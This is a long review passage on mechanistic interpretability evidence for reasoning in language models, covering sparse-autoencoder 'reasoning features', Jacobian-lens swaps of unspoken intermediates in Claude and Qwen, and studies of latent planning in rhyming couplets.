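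The researchers then steered the model by adding each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one feature raised the score from 93.2% to 95.4%. Another made the traces 20.5% longer but raised the score by only 0.8 percentage points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a harder competition, where a third feature raised the score from 53.3% to 66.7% and made the traces slightly shorter.

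These results show that the features affect what the model writes, but the evidence that they improve accuracy is weaker. In a preliminary test on MATH-500, only nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by half a point or more, and eight lowered it, by up to four points. Those nine went on to the full tests, which included MATH-500 again, so some of the gain is probably luck. A difference of 2.2 points is eleven problems out of 500, and the AIME result is a difference of four problems out of thirty.

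Even a solid gain could be explained in two ways. The feature might help solve the problem directly, or it might make the model write "let me check that" and the extra text that follows might improve the answer. Longer traces fit the second explanation. The AIME result fits it less well because those traces got shorter, but four problems are weak evidence.

Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in the base model, which had not been trained on reasoning traces, and found none. When they trained the dictionary further on the base model's activations for reasoning text, 4% of the features appeared. With the reasoning model's activations for reasoning text, 51% to 60% did. This is more interesting than the steering result, because a plain detector for "perhaps" ought to appear in any model that reads enough text containing "perhaps". So most of the 46 are probably not plain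 word detectors. They could still control a writing habit that the base model had not yet acquired.

Swapping features between runs avoids the unnaturally strong activations of steering. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein tried this on grade-school word problems with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. One prompt contained three worked examples followed by the problem, and the other contained only the problem. The models were therefore given written reasoning rather than producing it themselves. The researchers took the 20 features that differed most between the runs, copied their values from the run with examples into the run without, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

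In the larger model, the correct answer usually became more probable. In the smaller one, the effect varied widely and was often negative. As a control, Chen and colleagues copied features chosen at random, and in the larger model these often worked better than the top-ranked ones. They conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. That may be right, but then the experiment does not identify any one feature as the feature for reasoning.

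The improvement could also have a simpler explanation. Worked examples show that a number should come at the end, and a state carrying that information would raise the probability of the right number along with many wrong ones. Comparing the right number with plausible wrong ones would help separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues made the swap at layer 2 of a 32-layer model, which is early for a multi-step calculation to have taken place.

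The effects of suppressing a feature are also hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues turned off three very active features, one at a time, while the DeepSeek model wrote its reasoning. With one of them off, the output grew by 454% and became repetitive, words like "wait" became more frequent, and the final answer lost its required format. They interpret this as the model compensating for a blocked reasoning process. However, they measured words, symbols and formatting, not whether the answers were correct. Turning off such an active feature could produce much the same results simply by damaging the model's ability to write.

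### Testing the labels

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features like these are correctly named. They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text. It must stay inactive on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore". And it must stay active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic.

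They had a theoretical reason to expect failures. Suppose that the activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The random part stands for the many ways of wording and arranging the same reasoning. Even if the autoencoder's dictionary has exactly the right directions, its sparsity penalty $\lambda$ shrinks every entry by $\lambda/2$ and sets smaller entries to zero. The cue survives as $a - \lambda/2$. Each of the other entries has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so most of them vanish when $k$ is large. The expected squared length of what remains of them is at most

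$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, suppose $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$, and there are 100 other directions. The cue keeps three quarters of its strength. The other entries are typically around 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.25, and at most about 1.4% of their squared length remains.

Ma and colleagues present this calculation as motivation for their experiments, which is roughly as much weight as it deserves, because it assumes that the reasoning part of the vector has no stable direction of its own. If a network represented backtracking along one consistent direction, a sparse autoencoder could keep that direction as easily as it keeps the direction for "wait".

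The experiments compared 64-token excerpts from two collections of reasoning traces with excerpts of general web text. They ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between a feature's average activation on the two kinds of text, divided by the spread within them. The 100 highest-ranked features in each configuration (a combination of model, layer and dataset) became the candidates.

The token-injection test inserted a few of the words on which a candidate feature was most active into ordinary text. If the feature tracked reasoning, this should have made little difference. In the main results of the version published at ICML, between 45% and 90% of candidates became more active, depending on which of the 22 configurations was tested. (The first version, from January 2026, gave 59% to 94% across 20 configurations.) These percentages include effects as small as $d = 0.2$. The range is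 23% to 66% if only large effects ($d$ of at least 0.8) count. Two older Gemma models responded much less, with some effect on 43% to 56% of their candidates and a large effect on at most 8%. A few words therefore explain many of the candidates, but far from all.

Ma and colleagues then had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, search for counterexamples to the remaining features. It examined the passages on which a feature was most active and hypothesized what the feature responded to. It then wrote passages that fitted the hypothesis but contained no reasoning. These counted as false positives if they raised the feature's activation above half its previous maximum. It also paraphrased real reasoning, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds. Many features responded to openers such as "Let's break down"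 or to the formal phrasing of "We are given".

None of the 248 features in the main experiments passed, nor did any of another 117 in three other models. One of the experiments used the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues had trained, on the same model and layer. In that experiment, injected words affected 77% of the candidates on one dataset and 59% on the other, and none of the 40 features that went on to the counterexample search passed. But Ma and colleagues ranked the candidates by Cohen's $d$ rather than ReasonScore, so this result does not directly test the 46 features.

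The counterexample search is a severe test, possibly too severe, because Gemini had several attempts at making each feature fail and also judged whether the feature was genuine. Running the same search on a feature whose meaning few people dispute, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would be a useful check. If that feature also failed, the search would be rejecting good labels along with bad ones.

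In a small steering test, amplifying one candidate feature cut a Gemma model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal in their abstract, which doesn't fit that drop. But the drop is hard to interpret, because GPQA questions have four options and guessing would score about 25%. A score well below that suggests that many of the outputs no longer contained a usable answer, which can happen without any specific damage to the model's reasoning.

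### Recognising reasoning is different from doing it

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two sentences. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without using the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word but doesn't describe backtracking. A good detector of backtracking would be active on the first sentence and inactive on the second. But a model that reads the first sentence in a story may be representing a traveller's change of plans without backtracking itself.

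When a model concludes that "Ana is the oldest," the steps in its computation are states that concern the ages of particular people, and we wouldn't expect those states to be active when the model works on a geometry problem. The dispute over reasoning features is mostly about whether a feature serves as such a step or detects reasoning-like text.

Ma and colleagues' criteria test almost entirely for features that detect reasoning. A feature for a carried 1 would be inactive on every argument that involved no addition, so it would fail the requirement to be reliably active on reasoning and would probably never have reached the top 100. A feature for "Ana is older than Ben" might be active in a novel that mentions their ages and draws no conclusion, which would look like a false alarm under the second criterion. Yet either feature could be an indispensable step in reaching an answer.

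The experimental material has the same limitation, because the models were reading excerpts of existing solutions, and a model can predict the next word of someone else's solution without working out the answer. None of the three criteria concerns how later layers use a feature. Steering provides some evidence about this, but Ma and colleagues argue that its effect on benchmark scores is an unreliable guide to whether a feature encodes reasoning.

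Their result is therefore strong evidence against a common way of naming features, but very weak evidence about whether models reason. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information relevant to reasoning may be distributed over many features, or that a single feature may mix it with verbal cues. The example of the carried 1 shows that even a single feature with a clear meaning could also be a step in reasoning and fail their criteria.

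The paraphrase criterion is worth keeping, but it should apply instead to the state that represents a premise. "Ben is younger than Ana" gives the same information as "Ana is older than Ben". If the two sentences led to unrelated states and different conclusions, the model's steps would depend on the wording of the premise rather than the meaning. An experimenter can test for this by paraphrasing a premise and checking whether the state stays the same.

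Some of the failures also seem to come from the dictionaries rather than the models. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They then removed cue words from passages that still described backtracking without them. A feature from one of these autoencoders detected 66% of the edited passages, while features from two ordinary token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%. This suggests that the model they studied represents backtracking partly independently of the usual words, and that the ordinary dictionaries missed this. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) similarly found that features learned from whole reasoning steps could predict whether a step was correct and logical at least 10% more accurately than always guessing the most common label.

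These detectors are better, and they weaken any claim that sparse autoencoders can find only verbal cues. But they don't show that the model uses the features as steps in its reasoning. Averaging over a passage makes that harder to establish because it removes the timing and order of the states.

### When an internal state represents something

Detectors and steps would both need to represent something. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three conditions for saying that an internal state of a language model does so. The state must carry information about the thing it represents, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent, meaning that it can be wrong and cause the system to make errors.

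The Golden Gate Bridge feature clearly meets the first condition, since it is active for the bridge in both text and images. But carrying information is an easy condition to meet. Probes can find information about a coming rhyme even in models that do not use it. The steering experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the bridge feature at ordinary strengths. A researcher could test this by ablating the feature and checking whether the model gets worse at saying which city the bridge is in.

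The possibility of error is the least obvious condition. Suppose that a photograph of the red suspension bridge in Lisbon activates the feature, and the model answers that the bridge is in San Francisco. The feature seems to have misrepresented the bridge, but if it represented whatever activates it, it would be correctly representing "red suspension bridge". To help decide, a researcher could take the feature's value from an ordinary passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, insert it while the model reads about the Brooklyn Bridge, and ask which city the bridge is in. If the answer changes to San Francisco, later layers are using the inserted value as information about which bridge it is.

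Philosophers disagree about what else determines the content of a state. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that language models can have states that are about the world, but that training must have selected those states because of the information they carry about it. This condition raises the question of whether the bridge feature is about a bridge or only about how people write about one. In *Can Structural Correspondences Ground Real World Representational Content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iwan Williams considers cases in which relations among internal states match relations among things in the world, as when the distances between a model's states for cities correspond to the distances on a map. He holds that such a match gives the states content only if the model's success at a task depends on it.

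In *Representation in Large Language Models* (2025), Cameron Yetman argues that representations drive part of these models' behaviour, and that the models don't rely only on a lookup table of memorised responses. This claim is about representation in general, and it doesn't establish which states, if any, represent reasoning or carry it out.

The error condition makes Ma and colleagues' result harder to interpret. A feature that becomes active on "Please wait by the entrance" might be wrongly representing a change of plan or correctly representing the word "wait". A false positive alone doesn't show which, and a state that could never produce one could hardly be wrong. If the feature consistently responds to the same phrase, whatever the passage is about, it more plausibly represents the phrase. The best evidence would be whether later layers use the feature to revise an earlier result or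 only to make certain words more likely.

Even a feature that met every condition for representing reasoning would only represent it, just as the bridge feature represents a bridge without being one. A good test of whether a state is a step in the model's reasoning is to introduce an error into it and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose a researcher changes the state for "Ana is older than Ben" so that it represents the reverse, and leaves the state for "Ben is older than Cleo" unchanged. If the changed state is a step, the model should name Ben as the oldest.

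## Does an unspoken intermediate step show inference?

Researchers have run tests like this on questions that leave out a fact the answer depends on. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Someone working this out would first identify Texas and then recall its capital. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so if the network represents Texas along the way, that representation is an unspoken intermediate step.

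### Texas before Austin

The model could also have reached the answer without representing Texas, a possibility the experiment was meant to exclude. Plenty of text mentions Dallas, Austin and state capitals together, and a model that had stored a direct association between them would give the same completion.

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for the prompt. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" promote the output "Austin". They checked the graph by suppressing groups of features in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features that promote saying a capital changed little, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote saying a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. So the model represents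 which state is involved separately from the request for its capital.

The same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" activates features for California, and the model answers "Sacramento". The researchers then replaced the intermediate step in the Dallas run by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said "Dallas". A stored association between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because it has no Texas step to replace and no connection to Sacramento.

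In the Dallas case, both facts come from the model's memory, but what the model retrieves in the second step depends on the result of the first, as each column of a long addition depends on the carry. By that standard, the case is a very short piece of reasoning in the working sense, not only pattern completion done twice.

This evidence is limited, though. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route operates alongside a shortcut, and the replacement doesn't measure how much each contributes to the ordinary answer. They suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values, well outside the natural range, and some replacements that didn't involve US states needed even stronger interventions. They also chose their examples from the successes, and their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

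### Reading intermediates with the Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested intermediates on a larger scale with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. The lens translates a vector from the middle of the network into words that the vector tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. To build it, they measured how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer affects the residual stream at the final layer, and averaged the result:

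$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\; t \le u}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,u}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$, and $h_{L,u}$ is the residual stream at the final layer $L$ and position $u$, which is either $t$ itself or a later position. The derivative is a Jacobian matrix, which records how much each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. The average runs over these positions and over a thousand passages, $p$, that resemble pretraining text. To read a particular vector, the lens computes

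$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token, and the other two operations rescale the numbers and convert the scores to probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. Each token in the vocabulary also gets its own direction at each layer, namely a row of $W_U J_\ell$.

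Averaging over unrelated passages removes effects that are specific to one context. A direction for "spider" therefore generally makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. The tuned lens, an older method, is instead trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. On a question whose answer is "red" and whose unspoken intermediate is "Mars", the tuned lens shows "red" from fairly early in the network and mostly hides "Mars", while the Jacobian lens shows "Mars" before "red".

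### From eight legs to six

The main example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and at its middle layers the lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. That alone doesn't prove that the model uses "spider" to reach its answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, notes that such a state could be like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

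Gurnee and colleagues therefore swapped the intermediate for another. Let $v_s$ be the lens direction for the source word, "spider", and $v_t$ the direction for the target, "ant". The swap is

$$V = [v_s \; v_t], \qquad c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ extracts two coordinates, $c$, which measure how much of each direction the vector $h$ contains, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If the vector contained 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap would leave it with 1 of "spider" and 6 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions would stay the same. When the researchers made this swap at every token position over a range of layers, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

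This improves on the Dallas experiment in one respect, because the target takes on the strength that the source had in an ordinary run. The way the researchers built the lens also doesn't explain the result. They derived the "ant" direction from its tendency to make the model say "ant", so inserting it should have made that word more likely, but nothing in the construction links the direction to six legs. Later layers must have used the inserted direction as information about which animal the question meant.

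An intermediate could apparently also be a strategy, rather than a thing or place. In another prompt, the model read a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, a statement that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and an instruction to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping "repeat" for "switch" changed the answer from A to B, and the reverse swap changed it from B to A. The model had apparently settled on a strategy before working out which letter it required. A similar swap of a planned rhyme changed the words leading up to it.

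Gurnee and colleagues ran a more systematic test on 50 factual prompts, each with one unspoken intermediate. They swapped each intermediate for a random one from the same category, and counted the swap as a success only if the answer that fit the replacement became the model's top choice. Swaps succeeded on 54% of the prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in each of two larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The gap is eight prompts, too few to establish that larger models depend more on such intermediates. But a random replacement would hardly ever produce the matching answer by chance, so even 54% is strong evidence that the models can use the intermediate to produce many of these answers.

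### A hidden answer, or France plus a capital

The direction for an intermediate might already contain some of the answer. If the "ant" direction included a bit of "6", the swap would insert the answer directly, and the model would not have to work it out in a later step. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate or the answer over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate's direction worked by carrying the answer, both swaps should start to take effect at the same depth. Among successful trials in Sonnet 4.5, however, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier.

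Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers a subtler rival in one of the invited commentaries published together as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Suppose the prompt is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The direction for Paris might be roughly the direction for France plus a general direction for capital cities:

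$$v_{\text{Paris}} \approx v_{\text{France}} + v_{\text{capital}}$$

The model could then work out from "champagne" that the topic is French and, at the same time, from "capital" that the answer is a capital city, and add the results. It would never look up the capital of the country it had identified. Swapping France for China would still produce Beijing if Chinese places were arranged in the same way, so a successful swap doesn't rule this out.

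Under the rival explanation, the answer would still depend on both parts of the question, so the model wouldn't be purely memorising. But a single addition that works for any country would replace the second step, and the "two hops" would largely be a description imposed by the researcher. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude because of the timing result. If France and Paris were both expressions of one underlying Frenchness, swapping either should work about equally well at the same layers, but in the middle layers swapping the intermediate worked much better.

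The rival explanation also fits some cases better than others. It is easy to imagine one direction that leads from every country to its capital, but harder to imagine one that leads from every animal to its number of legs. A single direction is even harder to imagine for the prompt with the repeated choices, where "switch" means B only because the last choice was A. Nanda found that prompt particularly compelling and had no good alternative explanation for it.

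### What the rest of the representation does

A network may represent Texas or China in many directions, and the lens picks out only some of them. To find out whether these are the ones that matter, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. They split the resulting vector into its best approximation using 25 lens directions, which they call the J-space component, and the remainder. The J-space component usually accounted for only 10–15% of the variance.

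The researchers swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts. Swapping the J-space component produced the answer that matched the new intermediate concept on 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the original lens directions. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%. The remainder might have worked by causing later layers to write the new concept into the lens directions, so they repeated that swap while holding those directions at their ordinary values, and the success rate fell to 6%.

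Part of this advantage probably arises because the lens selects directions for their average effect on later output, so they should have more influence than the remainder. But that doesn't explain why the remainder's effect nearly disappears when the lens directions are held fixed. A good deal of information about China is apparently present but has little effect on the answer. A probe could read the intermediate from either part, so this is an example of the warning about probes.

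### Twenty-one, forty-two, forty-nine

A longer calculation also lets researchers test the order of the steps. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it correctly answers with 49 without writing out any steps. At the final token of the prompt, the results reached the top of the lens's ranking in the order someone would compute them: 21 about 71% of the way through the network, 42 roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last few layers.

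They confirmed the order without relying on the lens. They averaged the activations over many sums in which the first intermediate was 21 and over many in which it had some other value, then added the difference to the residual stream at a single layer. This changed the answer as expected at around 71% of the depth and had no effect earlier or later. The same intervention on 42 worked at around 79%, and on 49 only near the end. An intermediate therefore affects the answer only over a limited range of layers, at about the depth where it first appears in the lens.

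The most informative experiment inserted the same number in different places. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. In each case, later layers performed the remaining operations on the inserted number. If the inserted state had only made its own number a more likely output, both swaps would have favoured 63. Replacing a state for "doubled" with one for "tripled" also changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7, so the model seems to represent an operation as well as the values.

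This closely resembles the test with Ana, Ben and Cleo, in which changing one premise should change the conclusion in a particular way. It also makes the rival linear explanation less plausible, because a general closeness between numbers would not explain why 63 leads to 70 in one case and 133 in the other.

Much of the calculation remains hidden, though. Swapping the lens directions for 4 and 17 had essentially no effect, and 21 seemed to show up already computed. In the researchers' graph of this sum, most of the influence on the answer passed through parts of the vectors that the researchers couldn't identify with the lens. The experiments show that the model uses 21 to get 42, but not how it added 4 and 17.

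### Answers that change and text that doesn't

If a model used these representations for everything, a successful swap would provide little evidence about reasoning in particular, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for tasks that need the same information but don't depend on the lens directions. They showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that didn't name its language, then swapped the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" at the tokens of the question that followed.

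| Task | Usual output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

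Results were similar across eight passages. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all the tasks, so its appearance didn't indicate whether the model was using that representation. The model evidently has more than one way to use the fact that a passage is Spanish, since writing the next Spanish word doesn't require the representation it uses to name an author.

The continuation might have survived simply because the researchers altered the question but not the Spanish text, so the model could still copy its language from the text. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model read text with lines of roughly equal length and either continued it, which requires breaking lines at the right point, or answered a question about the length. At every position, the researchers shifted the model's representation of any count in the forties to the sixties. The model then gave 65 instead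 of 46 as the number of characters, and S instead of F as the first letter of that number. When it continued the text, the line breaks stayed where they were. However, the lens had shown no numbers during the continuation, so the swap may have had very little to change. The two experiments have different weaknesses, and together they make a reasonable case that some skilled text production bypasses these representations.

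Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Doing this over a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions almost to zero, but changed most predictions on ordinary text much less. Performance was nearly unaffected on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgments and extracting answers from a passage. On grade-school word problems, performance fell sharply when the model had to answer directly but much less when it could write out its steps, which is consistent with the model using written text as a scratchpad.

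But the ablation didn't harm only reasoning. Performance on translation, summaries, sonnets and an open-ended trivia test also fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Most of the tasks on which performance held up involve choosing an option or copying a phrase, while many of those on which it fell involve composing an answer. The lens directions are defined as directions for words the model may say later, so removing them might harm composition for reasons unrelated to inference. The word problems with written steps are evidence against this explanation, because they also require composition and performance on them held up fairly well.

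A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that these directions do more than prompt the model to say a word. The model read a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier of the layers where the lens is readable made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake. Removing it from later layers made "France" less likely, as expected. So the model seems to use the representation in the earlier layers to avoid answering "France".

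### Where the swaps fail

If a model reasons with an intermediate result, it should be able to use that result for more than one purpose. Once it has worked out that a question is about France, the same representation should help it find the capital, the language or the continent. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of France with that of China in prompts of each kind, and the model answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit should have affected at most one answer.

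The full results were much less consistent. The researchers tried sixteen such functions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words, with twelve swaps for each function. The fitting answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. The swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, sometimes for months, rarely for animals, and in none of the 48 trials for number words. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reasonably describes this as evidence that the model reuses the concept, but not that the concept perfectly controls the answer.

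Most failures occurred where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the lens's directions, or its working representation of a number may not match the direction for the corresponding word. The second would reflect a general weakness of the lens more than a fact about the model. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can't represent "photosynthesis" if the vocabulary splits that word into pieces. An experimental extension to longer names did replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the model's answer for the composer's nationality from Russian to German.

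Nanda's account of how models recall facts suggests another possible cause. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up many facts about him, such as basketball and Chicago, before anything indicates which will be needed. Unlike the two-hop questions, these prompts named the country or animal outright, so the model might have retrieved the relevant facts before the swap began. This would explain a failed swap even if the model has a shared representation, but not why the swap worked so well for countries.

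The failures make it risky to generalise from the best examples. The change from spider to ant swaps one named animal for another, and such swaps rarely worked. Swaps give good evidence about the prompts on which they succeed, but weak evidence in either direction when they fail.

### Replication on other models

Outsiders can't alter Claude's internal states, so independent checks have to use models whose weights are public. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model, using 25 passages. They reproduced several findings, including that the model uses English intermediates when working in other languages, and found weaker versions of others. Nanda considers the main claim, that models keep intermediate variables in a common internal space, very well supported.

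The results on multi-step questions in Qwen were less encouraging. Swapping the intermediate in the two-hop questions seemed at first to have a weak but real effect, but on closer examination, swapping the answer was always more effective. The same comparison had the opposite result in Claude, where it counted against the linear rival. The arithmetic experiment did not replicate at all.

Nanda gives possible causes that don't undermine the original findings. The two-hop questions were limited to ones Qwen could answer without written steps, so the set may have been too easy, with too many pairs like France and Paris whose directions are linearly related. The arithmetic failure could come from Qwen's weaker abilities or from an error by the experimenters. These explanations are plausible, but if many easy two-hop questions do have linearly related answers, a correct answer to one of them is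 poor evidence that Qwen, or any other model, took two steps. A better set would use relations that no single direction is likely to capture, such as the year a country joined the United Nations.

Other attempts have mostly tested the readout. *J-Space* describes a reproduction of the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, then shifted to body parts such as legs and claws. The reproduction didn't include a swap, so it shows that the intermediate is present but not that Gemma uses it. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes a failed attempt, on a much older and smaller model, to confirm that the lens makes early layers readable. That failure matters less for the question of inference, since Gurnee and colleagues also found little they could interpret in the first third of Claude's layers.

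Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an online tool for exploring such readouts, offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, which makes further tests fairly easy to run. Its developers warn that swaps in smaller models are easy to push too far, and that they had to alter fewer layers to get the desired result. This is a reason to fix the swap's strength and layers before running the test, since an experimenter who adjusts both until the expected answer appears could find an intermediate in almost anything.

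The evidence that a model uses the intermediate step in a two-hop question before it has the answer currently comes mainly from Claude, as does the evidence from arithmetic. The experiments are careful and support each other well, but they come from the company that makes Claude.

### Finding variables and finding algorithms

Nanda distinguishes variable interpretability, which identifies what a network represents, from algorithm interpretability, which identifies how it computes one thing from another. The Jacobian lens is a method of the first kind. It can show that 21 and then 42 are present, but researchers shouldn't expect it to reveal how the model gets from one to the other, except for what they can infer by changing the variables and watching the result.

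That exception matters because the swaps provide some information about the procedure as well as the representations. They show that 42 depends on 21, that the answer depends on 42, and that changing either value produces the arithmetically correct result, at least for the values tested. For this sum, it seems fair to say that Claude reached its answer by reasoning in the working sense. But the swaps don't show whether the model doubles 21 by a method that works for any number or has stored the fact that twice 21 is 42, because the dependence would look the same in both cases.

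Nanda and colleagues also found what may be a variable that describes a procedure. While Qwen read ambiguous sentences such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the lens often listed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Qwen normally recognised the pun, but when the researchers steered against these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. This could mean that the model represents the need to resolve an ambiguity and then acts on it. The results are preliminary, since the team picked the prompts by hand and merely ablating the tokens had little effect.

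The lens is also limited for arguments whose premises state relations, because it produces a list of words without showing how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues note that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't specify how the model connects them. This matters little for the spider question, because the intermediate is a single animal. But a list containing "Ana", "Ben" and "older" would look the same whether Ana or Ben was older. To test whether a model reasons from the premise that Ana is older than Ben, a researcher would need to find and reverse the relation itself, and replacing one word with another does not do that.

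## What evidence shows that a model plans ahead?

An intermediate such as Texas helps a model produce the next word. A state can also represent a word that the model won't write until the end of the line, because attention lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones. If that word affects how the model writes the rest of the line, the model seems to be planning. Rhyming verse is the usual test case, since the rhyme comes last but a good line has to lead up to it.

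### Reading the future from a network

Much of the earlier evidence for planning came from predicting a later word, or the topic of a later paragraph, from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that such predictions aren't enough to show planning. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could learn to predict the 6 from the model's activations while it is writing 2, because the current number determines all the later ones. But the model only has to add two each time, and it would write the same 4 if it had no representation of 6.

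Something similar can happen in real models. Hanna and Ameisen gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They trained a probe to predict, from the activations at the prompt's last token, which of four animals the model would choose. For Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 at almost every layer. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to the new animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases they still wrote the original one. The words before the animal didn't favour a particular one either. For example, one story continued with a "small, curious fox", but a cat would have fitted just as well.

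Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning, which is planning that a model doesn't write out, by two conditions. After an input of $n$ tokens, the model must have a state that represents some word or concept $t$, and that state must

1. cause the model to output $t$ at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$ (forward planning), and
2. cause the model to output a context that licenses $t$, meaning one in which $t$ fits (backward planning).

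Because $k$ is greater than 1, at least one other token must come first. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would satisfy the first condition but not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

The second condition is harder to meet and matters more for reasoning, since it requires the model to choose an earlier word because of a later one.

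### "Grab it" and "rabbit"

The best-known evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. In the attribution graph, features for the sound of "grab it" activated the features for both words, and the "rabbit" features later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

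Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model much more likely to end the next line with "habit". Suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a "green" feature taken from another poem made it likely to end with "green", even though that doesn't rhyme. When applied at one token at a time, this second intervention worked only at the line break.

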